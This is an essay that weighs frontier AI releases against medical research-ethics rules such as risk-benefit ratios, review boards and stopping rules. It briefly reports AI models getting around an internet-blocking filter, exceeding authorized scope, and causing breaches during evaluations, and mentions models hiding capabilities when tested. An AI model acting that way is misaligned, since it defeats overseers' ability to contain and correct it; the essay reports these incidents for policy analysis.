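The next table applies three tests to three imaginary models. The first is Steel's ratio of expected harm to expected benefit, which must be 1 or less. The second is Resnik's 1% ceiling on one person's risk of serious harm. The third is the minimal-risk limit for people who haven't consented, using the risk of a car ride to represent the risks of daily life. All the probabilities and numbers of lives saved are assumptions.

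| Model | Chance it kills everyone | Expected deaths | Lives saved | Ratio | 1% ceiling | Minimal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 500 | Fails (16) | Passes | Passes |
| Research assistant | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 2 million | Passes (0.4) | Passes | Fails |
| Medical breakthrough | 1 in 50 | 160 million | 300 million | Passes (0.53) | Fails | Fails |

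A board that looked only at individual risk would approve the writing assistant, because it puts no single person in much danger. But it fails the ratio test because it does so little good. The research assistant would be acceptable if everyone were an informed volunteer, but its risk is about 30 times that of a car ride, which is too much to impose on people who haven't been asked. The third model saves the most lives but breaks both limits on individual risk.

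None of the tests takes into account that everyone would die at once. A hazard that kills 8,000 people scattered around the world has the same expected deaths and individual risk as a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, but only extinction prevents all future generations. Häggström notes that if we count 10 million billion possible future people, an older estimate of Bostrom's, the one-in-a-million model has an expected toll of 10 billion. He thinks this calculation is an impractical detour, since the people alive now are reason enough to worry. He is also reluctant to call a risk forbidden just because a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss gives a large number. His reluctance seems right, but the same caution should apply to a company that multiplies a tiny probability of curing aging by the world's population.

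### What the experts' estimates can and can't tell a board

Häggström picked one in a million as an illustration, and most published estimates are far higher. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones uses 1% over roughly the next decade as a cautious baseline. Häggström puts the risk well into double digits.

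These estimates cover AI as a whole, but the board is judging one model. If the total risk were 5%, shared equally by 50 releases, each release would carry a risk of about 0.1%. That is 8 million expected deaths, and a thousand times the risk in Häggström's illustration. An equal split is unrealistic, because a chatbot slightly better than last year's may add almost no risk, while the first model that can run a laboratory by itself might carry most of it. A board can't use the survey to determine which kind of model it is judging.

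The benefits of a single model are no easier to estimate, and the company supplying the figures wants to sell the model. Lead investigators were too optimistic about their own trials, and there is little reason to expect AI companies to judge their own models more accurately.

A board would also have to make sure that the company had reduced the risk before weighing it against the benefits. Judging by Jones's figures, this step could be demanding. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $10 per person, or about $3.4 billion for the US population alone. If a $100 million safeguard would halve that risk, a company that left it out would fail the requirement no matter how useful its model was. By the same method, removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income. Jones finds that spending at least 1%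 of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. The exceptions are mostly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

### The Faust parameter and repeated releases

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines his "Faust parameter" as the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says it might be as high as 2%.

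People easily confuse this figure with Aaronson's estimate of the actual danger, which is also about 2%. That estimate is the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction. He gave a similar or higher chance that the race would play a central role in saving humanity, and favored continuing with extreme caution. In *On being wrong about AI*, he joked that his "rigorous Bayesian methodology" was to take the geometric mean of 50%, which his most worried friends might consider sane, and 0.1%, which everyone else might.

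Häggström uses the Faust parameter more broadly, as the level of extinction risk below which AI development should go on. He warns against applying it to each release separately. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one model, it would seem acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's model.

| Releases | Total risk at 2% each | Total risk at 0.1% each | Total risk at one in a million each |
|---|---|---|---|
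| 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 35 | 51% | 3.4% | 0.0035% |
| 100 | 87% | 9.5% | 0.01% |

If each release carried a 2% risk of human extinction, humanity would be slightly more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

The table assumes that the risk of each release is independent of the others, which probably isn't true. If a model causes no disaster, that is some evidence that a similar model built the same way won't either. But companies release new models because they are more capable, so a safe record with weak models may be little evidence that strong ones are safe. Either way, a board that approved each model without considering the others would be making a mistake.

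Medical review boards can usually ignore how risk adds up across studies because different studies recruit different people. A hundred studies that each carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of death don't put anyone at a 1% risk unless the same person joins them all. But each frontier AI model exposes the same 8 billion people to risk, and no single company controls the total.

### When the participants are also the beneficiaries

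In most of the studies that worry ethicists, volunteers bear the risk and other people get the benefit. A frontier model puts everyone at risk but could also benefit everyone. If each person's expected benefit from the model offsets their own risk, nobody bears any net risk. The model then meets any ceiling on net risk, and the numerator of Steel's ratio is zero.

Bostrom makes the best-known argument of this kind. He compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Russell and others have compared it to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects that comparison because declining to play roulette is safe, whereas everyone alive will die without better medicine.

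His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

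The 97% figure assumes that everyone gets the medicine if nobody is killed. That might be reasonable for superintelligence, but it isn't for the model a company wants to release next month. Suppose this model raises the chance of such medicine by 1 in 10,000. It would then add about 50 days to average life expectancy, and the acceptable risk would fall to about 0.3%. That is still much higher than one in a million, but it depends entirely on the 1 in 10,000 figure, which is invented.

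An average also hides large differences between people. The table shows how much extra life a person would need to expect from a model, if it doesn't kill everyone, to make up for the chance that it does. The figures for remaining years of life are assumptions.

| Person | Years left without the model | Extra life needed at one in a million | Extra life needed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy child | 75 | 39 minutes | 18 months |
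| Healthy 40-year-old | 40 | 21 minutes | 10 months |
| 80-year-old | 8 | 4 minutes | 2 months |
| Person with a terminal illness | 0.5 | 16 seconds | 4 days |

A model that carried a 2% risk and added six months to everyone's life would be a good bet for the 80-year-old but a bad one for the child. Bostrom accepts that such conflicts exist, and says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off, he adds, would move the best launch date earlier still. He rejects the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years, which would favor the young and a later date. He argues that people may value extra years less today only because old age is often painful and lonely.

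The medical rules protect children more than an average across people would, because the child's own expected benefit has to justify the risk and compare well with the alternatives. A benefit to the child's grandfather doesn't count. One alternative for the child is to wait ten years for a safer model, which the grandfather probably can't do.

In Bostrom's later models, which allow for waiting, launching at once is usually best when the initial risk is low. When the risk is higher, the best delay is typically a few years at most, unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have the finished system to study, so he often favors developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. In one version, developers test the system repeatedly, launching sooner if it passes and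 waiting longer if it fails. This resembles a phased drug trial, although the tests he imagines can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

### Bostrom's critics

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also complains that Bostrom leaves out future generations and assumes that people mainly want more good years for themselves. He thinks few ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

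Bostrom says that he considers only people alive today, and that his models don't by themselves imply any policy. A commenter on the forum LessWrong predicted that people would quote *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to argue for acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the paper's perspective all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view.

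The surgery comparison is a fair reply to people who treat doing nothing as safe, but a much weaker defense of a company, because patients choose surgery and can refuse it without affecting other patients. People may reasonably refuse surgery that would increase their life expectancy, and surgeons are not allowed to operate on them against their will.

### Why extra income counts for so little

Most of the benefits that AI companies can show today are economic, and they turn out to justify very little risk of death. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works through an example:

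1. AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.
2. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.
3. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the growth rate divided by the risk (here, 10) is higher than that multiple (here, 6).
4. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them, so the multiple rises. Society should stop using the AI when it reaches 10.

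In Jones's model, how long society should use the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its worth to people. With logarithmic utility, where doubling a person's income always adds the same amount of well-being, society should use the AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times richer and face a one-in-three chance of extinction. In the next case Jones tries, extra money loses its worth faster, and society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. In the case after that, where it loses its worth faster still, the acceptable risk is 2%.

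If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the growth rate divided by the risk is only 5, so society should never start using AI, whichever of the three values is right. A difference of one percentage point therefore changes the result from 40 years of AI to none, and Jones says he made up both risk figures.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly concludes that if extra money loses its value faster than in the logarithmic case, very little extinction risk is acceptable, however much AI speeds up growth. Medicine is the major exception, and in slides from 2025, Jones estimates that even quite risk-averse people should accept a 25% risk if AI would halve the death rate, because it makes little difference to them whether cancer or AI kills them.

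So a board should ask mainly how many deaths a model will prevent, and give much less weight to how much money it will make. This fits Steel's ratio, which counts only effects on health. It weakens the case of a company whose main evidence of benefit is that programmers finish their work sooner. Very poor people are an important exception, since more income can greatly improve their lives, and Jones expects them to be more willing to take risks.

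These calculations are also easy to get wrong. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's work to cases where society can pause AI development. An update in August 2025 reported an error in the code behind the pause results, and with the corrected code, a pause is the best choice in some cases. The acceptable risk also depends on who is deciding. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that selfish people who want to survive should accept even larger risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole, which is a reason not to leave the choice to a few executives who hope to live for centuries.

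### What would happen without the release

The benefits and risks of releasing a model depend on what would happen without the release. Bostrom is right that nobody can choose a future without risk. Aaronson similarly says that even before AI, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century well above 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. If a model reduced those dangers, a board should count that as a benefit. But the company would have to show how this particular model reduces them, and a model that helps defend computer networks may also help attack them.

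A company may also argue that a rival will release something equally dangerous anyway. The Common Rule seems to support this argument, since a board counts only the risk that the study adds. But one more release can add almost as much risk as it would if there were no rivals. Suppose five companies each plan to release a model with a 2% chance of killing everyone. If the risks are independent, the total is 9.6%. The fifth model adds about 1.8 percentage points of that, compared with 2 if it were the only one.

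The argument works only if the release replaces a rival's. If a company's model carries a 1% risk and keeps a 2% model off the market, the release makes people safer. If both models come out, the total risk is about 3%. Companies usually release their models even when a competitor has already released one. A release can also make rivals hurry, and Aaronson's friends accused OpenAI of baiting Google into a race this way.

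A board should therefore want evidence that a release will displace something worse, and shouldn't accept a general claim that someone else would release a similar model anyway. Otherwise all five companies could win approval by making that claim about each other.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful companies or into secret military programs, or computers might improve so much during the pause that progress afterward is sudden and more dangerous. These are serious objections to a badly designed global pause, but they have less force against rejecting one model until its developer fixes it.

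### Applying the long-range effects clause

Whether a frontier model meets the requirement could depend on the long-range effects clause, which excludes later uses of a study's knowledge from the risks the board considers.

A board could clearly consider the risk that a model breaks into a hospital's computers during a test, because the test would cause the harm. It would probably have to ignore the risk that engineers use what they learned from the model to build a more dangerous one. Misuse is harder to classify, because a criminal who uses the model to plan an attack is using a product, and it isn't obvious that this counts as applying knowledge gained in research.

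Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to everyone's death and would save 400,000 lives. Its ratio of expected deaths to lives saved is 800,000 to 400,000, or 2, so it fails. Now suppose that 90% of the danger comes from later models built with knowledge gained from this one. If the board leaves that danger out, expected deaths fall to 80,000 and the ratio to 0.2, so the model passes even though it is as dangerous as before.

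The clause excludes only long-range risks, so the company could still count a cure that one of those later models discovers. It makes more sense to count long-range effects on both sides. If a board ignored them on both sides, it would be comparing a small immediate danger with today's conveniences, and would miss nearly everything that makes frontier AI frightening or attractive. A board of doctors and local residents would find it very difficult to weigh long-range effects, but dropping the largest risk because it is hard to estimate would be worse.

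### Choosing the best uses

A model that passes the ratio test may still be a poor way to get its benefits. The research assistant, for example, saves 2 million lives but carries 800,000 expected deaths. Suppose the company could instead offer it only to vetted medical laboratories, and that this would save 1.5 million lives with 80,000 expected deaths, a tenth as many.

| Release | Expected deaths | Lives saved | Ratio |
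|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted laboratories only | 80,000 | 1.5 million | 0.05 |
| Everyone | 800,000 | 2 million | 0.4 |
| Added by opening it to everyone | 720,000 | 0.5 million | 1.44 |

Both releases meet the requirement, but opening the model to everyone adds more expected deaths than it prevents. A board that looks only at the total would miss this, because the laboratories' benefits outweigh the added harm. Component analysis, which judges each procedure separately, is meant to catch such cases.

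Steel would normally leave comparisons between projects to funders. That makes sense if the alternative to a chatbot is malaria research, but less sense if the same company could release the same model more safely. Steel himself assumes that a board tests the proportionality of the best version of a study, and the unrestricted research assistant isn't the best version of that project.

Companies already do some of this. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

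### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Ibo van de Poel requires only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit from an experimental technology, and relies on other conditions to limit the harm. He doesn't ask for a ratio of risks to benefits because, he argues, weighing them requires fairly accurate knowledge of both, which people lack about such a technology. His 2015 list has sixteen conditions, and the right-hand column compares each with frontier AI in late 2026.

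| Condition | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits | Partly met: companies test first, but they disagree about how much testing is enough |
| 2. Monitoring, with privacy protected | Partly met: possible on a company's own servers, but not for published models |
| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Partly met: companies have paused work, but can't recall published models |
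| 4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible | Not met in several evaluations |
| 5. Deliberate scaling up, to limit harm and learn more | Partly met: staged releases, but the stages can be short |
| 6. Flexibility, without locking society into the technology | Doubtful: businesses are rebuilding their work around these models |
| 7. No undermining of society's resilience | Unclear: models can help both attackers and defenders |
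| 8. Reasonable to expect social benefits | Met |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Partly met within companies, poorly between them |
| 10. Subjects are informed | Partly met for users, hardly at all for others |
| 11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies | Not met in the US or the EU, where no public body has to approve each model |
| 12. Subjects can influence the experiment | Mostly not met |
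| 13. Subjects can withdraw | Met only for some users |
| 14. Vulnerable people are protected or particularly benefit | Partly met: some protections for children and people in crisis |
| 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Not shown |
| 16. Harm is reversible or compensated | Impossible for extinction, uncertain for lesser harms |

Containment has the clearest evidence against it. The attack on Hugging Face and the breaches by Anthropic's models all happened during evaluations, when a company should have the most control.

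The companies did show some willingness to stop. In September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a filter meant to block its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported that the company then paused other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope. But the companies made these decisions themselves, and van de Poel also wants the people exposed to an experiment to have a say in when it stops.

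OpenAI scaled up access to GPT-6 Astra quickly. It gave the model to a limited set of organizations on September 3 and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days," according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. A few days may be enough to notice that a model flatters people too much, but not to learn how it affects employment or whether criminals have found a new use for it.

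Withdrawal can be difficult even for users. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* (Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues, 2023) applies the same sixteen conditions to AI and robots at work, and points out that employees may feel pressured to join tracking programs that are officially voluntary. Someone whose employer requires an AI system can quit, but they give up much more than someone who leaves a medical trial.

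Van de Poel says that his list of conditions isn't a checklist, and that strong enough moral reasons can override a condition, so missing several doesn't automatically rule out frontier AI. The more basic difficulty is that he wants society to learn by trial and error. That works for sunscreen containing nanoparticles, because people can survive a mistake and correct it, but not for a technology whose first serious mistake could kill everyone. Van de Poel is wary of planning around frightening but unlikely scenarios, such as tiny robots that consume the planet. He would have to know that an AI catastrophe is similarly unlikely before setting it aside, and many AI researchers think it isn't.

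His approach still has some value against extreme risks if smaller failures come first. The incidents of 2026 were smaller failures that revealed weaknesses in containment while the damage was limited, and OpenAI changed its plans as a result. But nobody can guarantee that a dangerous system will fail in smaller ways first.

### Whether companies weigh benefits

The developers' safety frameworks mostly set limits on risk. Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, as Häggström describes it, OpenAI tested a model in four dangerous areas, such as cybersecurity, and rated the risk in each from low to critical. The highest of the four became the model's overall rating, which determined what OpenAI could do with the model. A model's usefulness didn't affect its rating.

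OpenAI's April 2025 version kept that approach. Before deploying a model with a "High" capability in a dangerous area, the company needed safeguards that sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm, but it didn't have to show that the model's benefits justified the remaining risk. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI planned to revise its rules.

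Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the test is similarly whether mitigations have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. The first version, from May 2024, mentioned striking the best balance between reducing risks and preserving access and innovation, but gave no method for doing so.

Until Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the policy also required safeguards that kept risks below acceptable levels. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy itself now includes the argument about rivals. OpenAI's 2025 framework was narrower, allowing the company to adjust its requirements if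 another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had actually changed, publicly disclose the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, largely lets the companies that sign it decide how much risk is acceptable. They must say in advance how they will judge whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, usually by defining levels of dangerous capability, and must include a safety margin. They may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. The code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe and doesn't require companies to compare the risks with the benefits.

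A limit on risk alone has the advantage that a company can't get around it by exaggerating how much good its model will do, but it treats a trivial model and a lifesaving one alike. A limit of one in a million would allow the writing assistant, even though the assistant is expected to kill 16 times as many people as it saves. A board applying the medical requirement would reject the assistant.

Both approaches depend on someone measuring the risk correctly, and Häggström doubts that the companies can. No finite set of tests covers every situation a released model will encounter, and a capable model might recognize a test and hide what it can do. He compares OpenAI's release of GPT-4 with the first nuclear explosion, in 1945. Physicists had studied whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and thought it very unlikely, but they recommended further work, and the people in charge detonated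 the bomb without it. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 report that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that fully characterizing the risks needed further research, but it released the model without that research.

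## Choosing who makes the judgement

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it decided for itself whether the risks of the model it had built were acceptable. In medicine, researchers can't make that decision about their own study. They usually want it to go ahead, so an independent committee judges the risks.

### What Helsinki requires of a committee

Paragraph 23 of the Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to get approval from a research ethics committee before the study begins. The committee must have the independence and authority to resist pressure from the researcher, the sponsor or anyone else, and at least one member must come from the general public. The American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024) also lists sufficient resources and familiarity with local circumstances as requirements. If a study involves more than one country, committees in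 both the sponsoring and host countries must approve it.

The committee keeps its authority once the study is running. It may monitor the work, recommend changes, suspend the study or withdraw its approval. Researchers have good reason to accept its recommendations, because it can stop the study. They also can't change the study's plan without its approval.

Paragraph 23 doesn't specify who should pay the committee. American universities generally fund their own boards, but they also want the grants that approved studies bring in. Drug companies often pay a commercial board instead. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, tested commercial boards with an invented study in which surgeons would pour about a liter of gel into patients' abdomens to prevent scarring. Two boards rejected it, and a third approved it unanimously.

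Two boards turned down a paying customer, so payment doesn't always buy approval. The bigger problem was that the sponsor could choose its reviewer, and a real company could have ignored the two rejections and gone ahead with the third board's approval.

### Monitoring boards and stopping rules

A committee approves a trial before anyone knows the results. Evidence of harm may build up during the trial, when the doctors and patients often don't know who is getting which treatment. Many large trials therefore have a data and safety monitoring board, a small group of independent doctors and statisticians who can see the results for each treatment as they come in.

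These boards usually agree on a stopping rule in advance, because checking the results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a drug has no effect. If statisticians test the results once at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. If they test five times as the data come in, and stop at the first positive result, that chance rises to about 14%.

A common rule, devised by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, keeps the total chance of a false positive at 5% by requiring much stronger evidence early in the trial. With five checks, the board stops at the first only if chance alone would produce so large a difference no more than about five times in a million. By the last check, the threshold is about 4 in 100. Boards often stop a trial on weaker evidence when the difference suggests harm.

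In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers gave heart attack survivors either a drug that suppresses irregular heartbeats or a placebo. Doctors were already prescribing these drugs widely because irregular heartbeats were a known warning sign of sudden death. In April 1989, researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, on the monitoring board's advice. Both drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but raised the risk of death. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on the placebo.

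No review committee could have known this when it approved the trial. The monitoring board found out because it had the data and a comparison group. These boards usually only advise the sponsor, which makes the final decision. But a sponsor that ignored evidence like this would have to answer to the review committee and the regulator, and either could stop the trial.

### Does ethics review prevent harm?

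It is much harder to show that approval in advance saves lives. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) examined 43 studies of US review boards, most of them about how boards are organized and how consistently they decide. It concluded that researchers still needed to find out how well boards protect participants.

The drawbacks are easier to measure. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green et al., 2006) describes getting approval for an observational study at 43 clinics for US veterans. It took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months, more than two years of full-time work for one person. The local boards disagreed about how much review the study needed, and two insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants.

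Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that the system of research review boards does more harm than good and should be abolished. He thinks researchers rarely harm participants seriously, and that boards delay or distort research that would save lives. Simon Whitney, a doctor and ethicist, makes a similar complaint in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023), but he would keep the boards and reform them.

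Their best argument is that a review board that wants to stay out of trouble will be too cautious. Suppose a new treatment would save 12,000 lives a year. If ethics review delays it by a month, 1,000 people die, but nobody knows who they are and nobody blames the board. People do blame the board if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved. The example assumes that the treatment works and that review causes the delay, but many experimental treatments fail.

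Defenders reply that the harms boards prevent are also invisible. If a researcher drops a dangerous idea because a board would reject it, there is no injured volunteer to count. They can also point out that regulators have reduced some of the waste. Since 2020, the Common Rule has required most federally funded studies with more than one US site to use a single board.

In the Tuskegee study, US government researchers observed about 400 Black men with untreated syphilis from 1932 to 1972, long after penicillin had become the standard treatment. A panel of doctors reviewed the study in 1969 and let it continue. Critics of independent review can cite this as a failure of review, while defenders can answer that independence matters precisely because the agency running the study had convened the panel.

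Researchers' opinions of review boards are mixed too. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) cites complaints about bureaucracy, inefficiency and inconsistent decisions, but also surveys in which people generally considered the boards useful and necessary.

The critics seem right about low-risk studies, where a board can prevent little harm and may cause long delays. Their argument is weaker for frontier AI. A medical board has some reason to approve studies, which can bring in grants or fees, but it also takes the blame if a volunteer dies, which pushes it toward caution. An AI company earns money from a release while other people bear most of the risk, so it is more likely to be too lax.

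### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Few AI projects ever reach a review board. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, explain that boards at their university, Stanford, don't treat a study of an algorithm as research on human subjects. The long-range effects clause also tells boards to leave aside what people later do with the findings. In response, they created the Ethics and Society Review, which considers risks to society and works as follows:

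1. Researchers applying to a large AI grant program at Stanford describe the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also explain how they will reduce those risks.
2. The program chooses the proposals it wants to fund on their merits.
3. At least two faculty members from different fields read each of these proposals. They can ask the researchers to respond to their concerns or change their plans.
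4. The panel makes a recommendation, and the program releases the money only when the review is complete.

The panel can recommend against funding a project, but the program makes the final decision. In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a further response on all 6 large proposals and 10 of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41.

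For 26 of the 35 small projects, panelists raised at least one risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned. Their most frequent concern was harm to particular groups, such as people too poor to use a new tool. They also often asked researchers to involve the people a project would affect, or to consider how someone could misuse the technology.

One team wanted to build a sensor that detects stress at work. Its members recognized that an oppressive employer could use it to monitor staff, but said only that they would take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific protections, and after some discussion the team promised to describe the sensor's privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper about the project. Those descriptions might influence other engineers, but they wouldn't stop an employer from building a sensor without those features.

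Lead researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again, but among those the panel hadn't asked for a further response, 37% would do so only if required. Some researchers had applied to the program partly because of the review, so the group may have been unusually sympathetic to it.

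In an interview, a medical researcher complained that the Stanford panel hadn't helped the team decide whether the project's positives outweighed its negatives, which is the judgment the Common Rule requires of a review board. The panel does consider benefits, but it concentrates on helping researchers reduce risks. It supported every proposal in its first year, so that year's record doesn't show whether it would stop a project whose risks were too high.

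The method works because academics need grants. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could tie review to another resource, such as permission to hire, and frontier AI companies would have to do something like this because they don't need grants. Computing power would probably work better for them. A company could withhold the chips for a large training run until an outside panel had finished its review.

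### Impact statements and unreported review

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tried to get researchers to judge their own work by requiring a statement on its possible good and bad effects on society. Reviewers could flag papers for ethical concerns, and flagged papers that were also technically strong went to a pool of ethics advisers. Prunkl and colleagues report that 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

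The advisers' review had some effect, but it came very late. Authors submit a paper after doing the research, so rejecting it can't undo harm the work has already caused. Rejection may not keep the results secret either, since AI researchers often post papers online before a conference accepts them.

Researchers may also be bad at predicting how their work will affect society. Prunkl and colleagues describe a case in which nanoscientists applying for a British grant had to list any potential environmental, health or societal impacts. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory accidents, and some later said they had felt out of their depth.

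In 2021, NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement. Authors now fill in a checklist that includes a question about harmful effects on society, and the conference can still send papers for ethics review.

Even AI studies that clearly involve people often don't mention independent review. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, examined papers published at the NeurIPS and AAAI conferences between 2021 and 2023. About 9% of them collected new data from people. Of those, 25.8% reported independent ethical review (53.6% at NeurIPS and 9.9% at AAAI).

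The true share may be higher, because some authors may have had a review and not mentioned it. McKee also used a language model to classify the papers, and it could have made mistakes. There is also no agreement on whether research participants include the many people AI researchers pay online to label data or rate a model's answers.

### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act contains rules much like those of medical research ethics. Article 60 applies when a company wants to test certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before selling them. These are mainly systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. The company must get a national authority to approve its test plan, although 30 days without a reply can count as approval. A test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. The authority can inspect the test without warning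 and suspend it.

Article 61 requires the people in the test to give informed consent. Article 60 lets them withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them. The police can test a system without consent if asking for it would defeat the test, but the test must not harm the people involved. The Act's original timetable applied both articles from August 2, 2026.

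These rules don't cover a frontier model just because it is powerful. A company needs official approval and the applicants' consent to test software for sorting job applications on 200 applicants, but it can release a new chatbot to 200 million people without either. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful general-purpose models. The European Commission can evaluate a model and order a company to withdraw it, but the company doesn't need the Commission's permission to train or release it.

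The US government has relied on voluntary promises from AI companies. In the White House accord of September 2026, they pledged to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator," according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The accord did not settle who should fund the evaluators or how much they should see. An audit law such as Illinois's can make outside scrutiny compulsory, but the company usually pays the auditors, and they normally report on what it has done rather than license its products.

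US policy is stricter for dangerous pathogen research, since a national body reviews some projects before the government funds them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same promise. Outside experts had tested both companies' models before, but often only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and wants to do this embedded work, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the attack did happen before any release.

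The companies and the evaluators then negotiated over who would control the findings. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

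Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on October 15 that six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

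Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs approval to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Yet the first embedded evaluator it named was the consulting firm Accenture, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would pay for the work. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is probably too large to depend on this income, but it also sells AI deployment services, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

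On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

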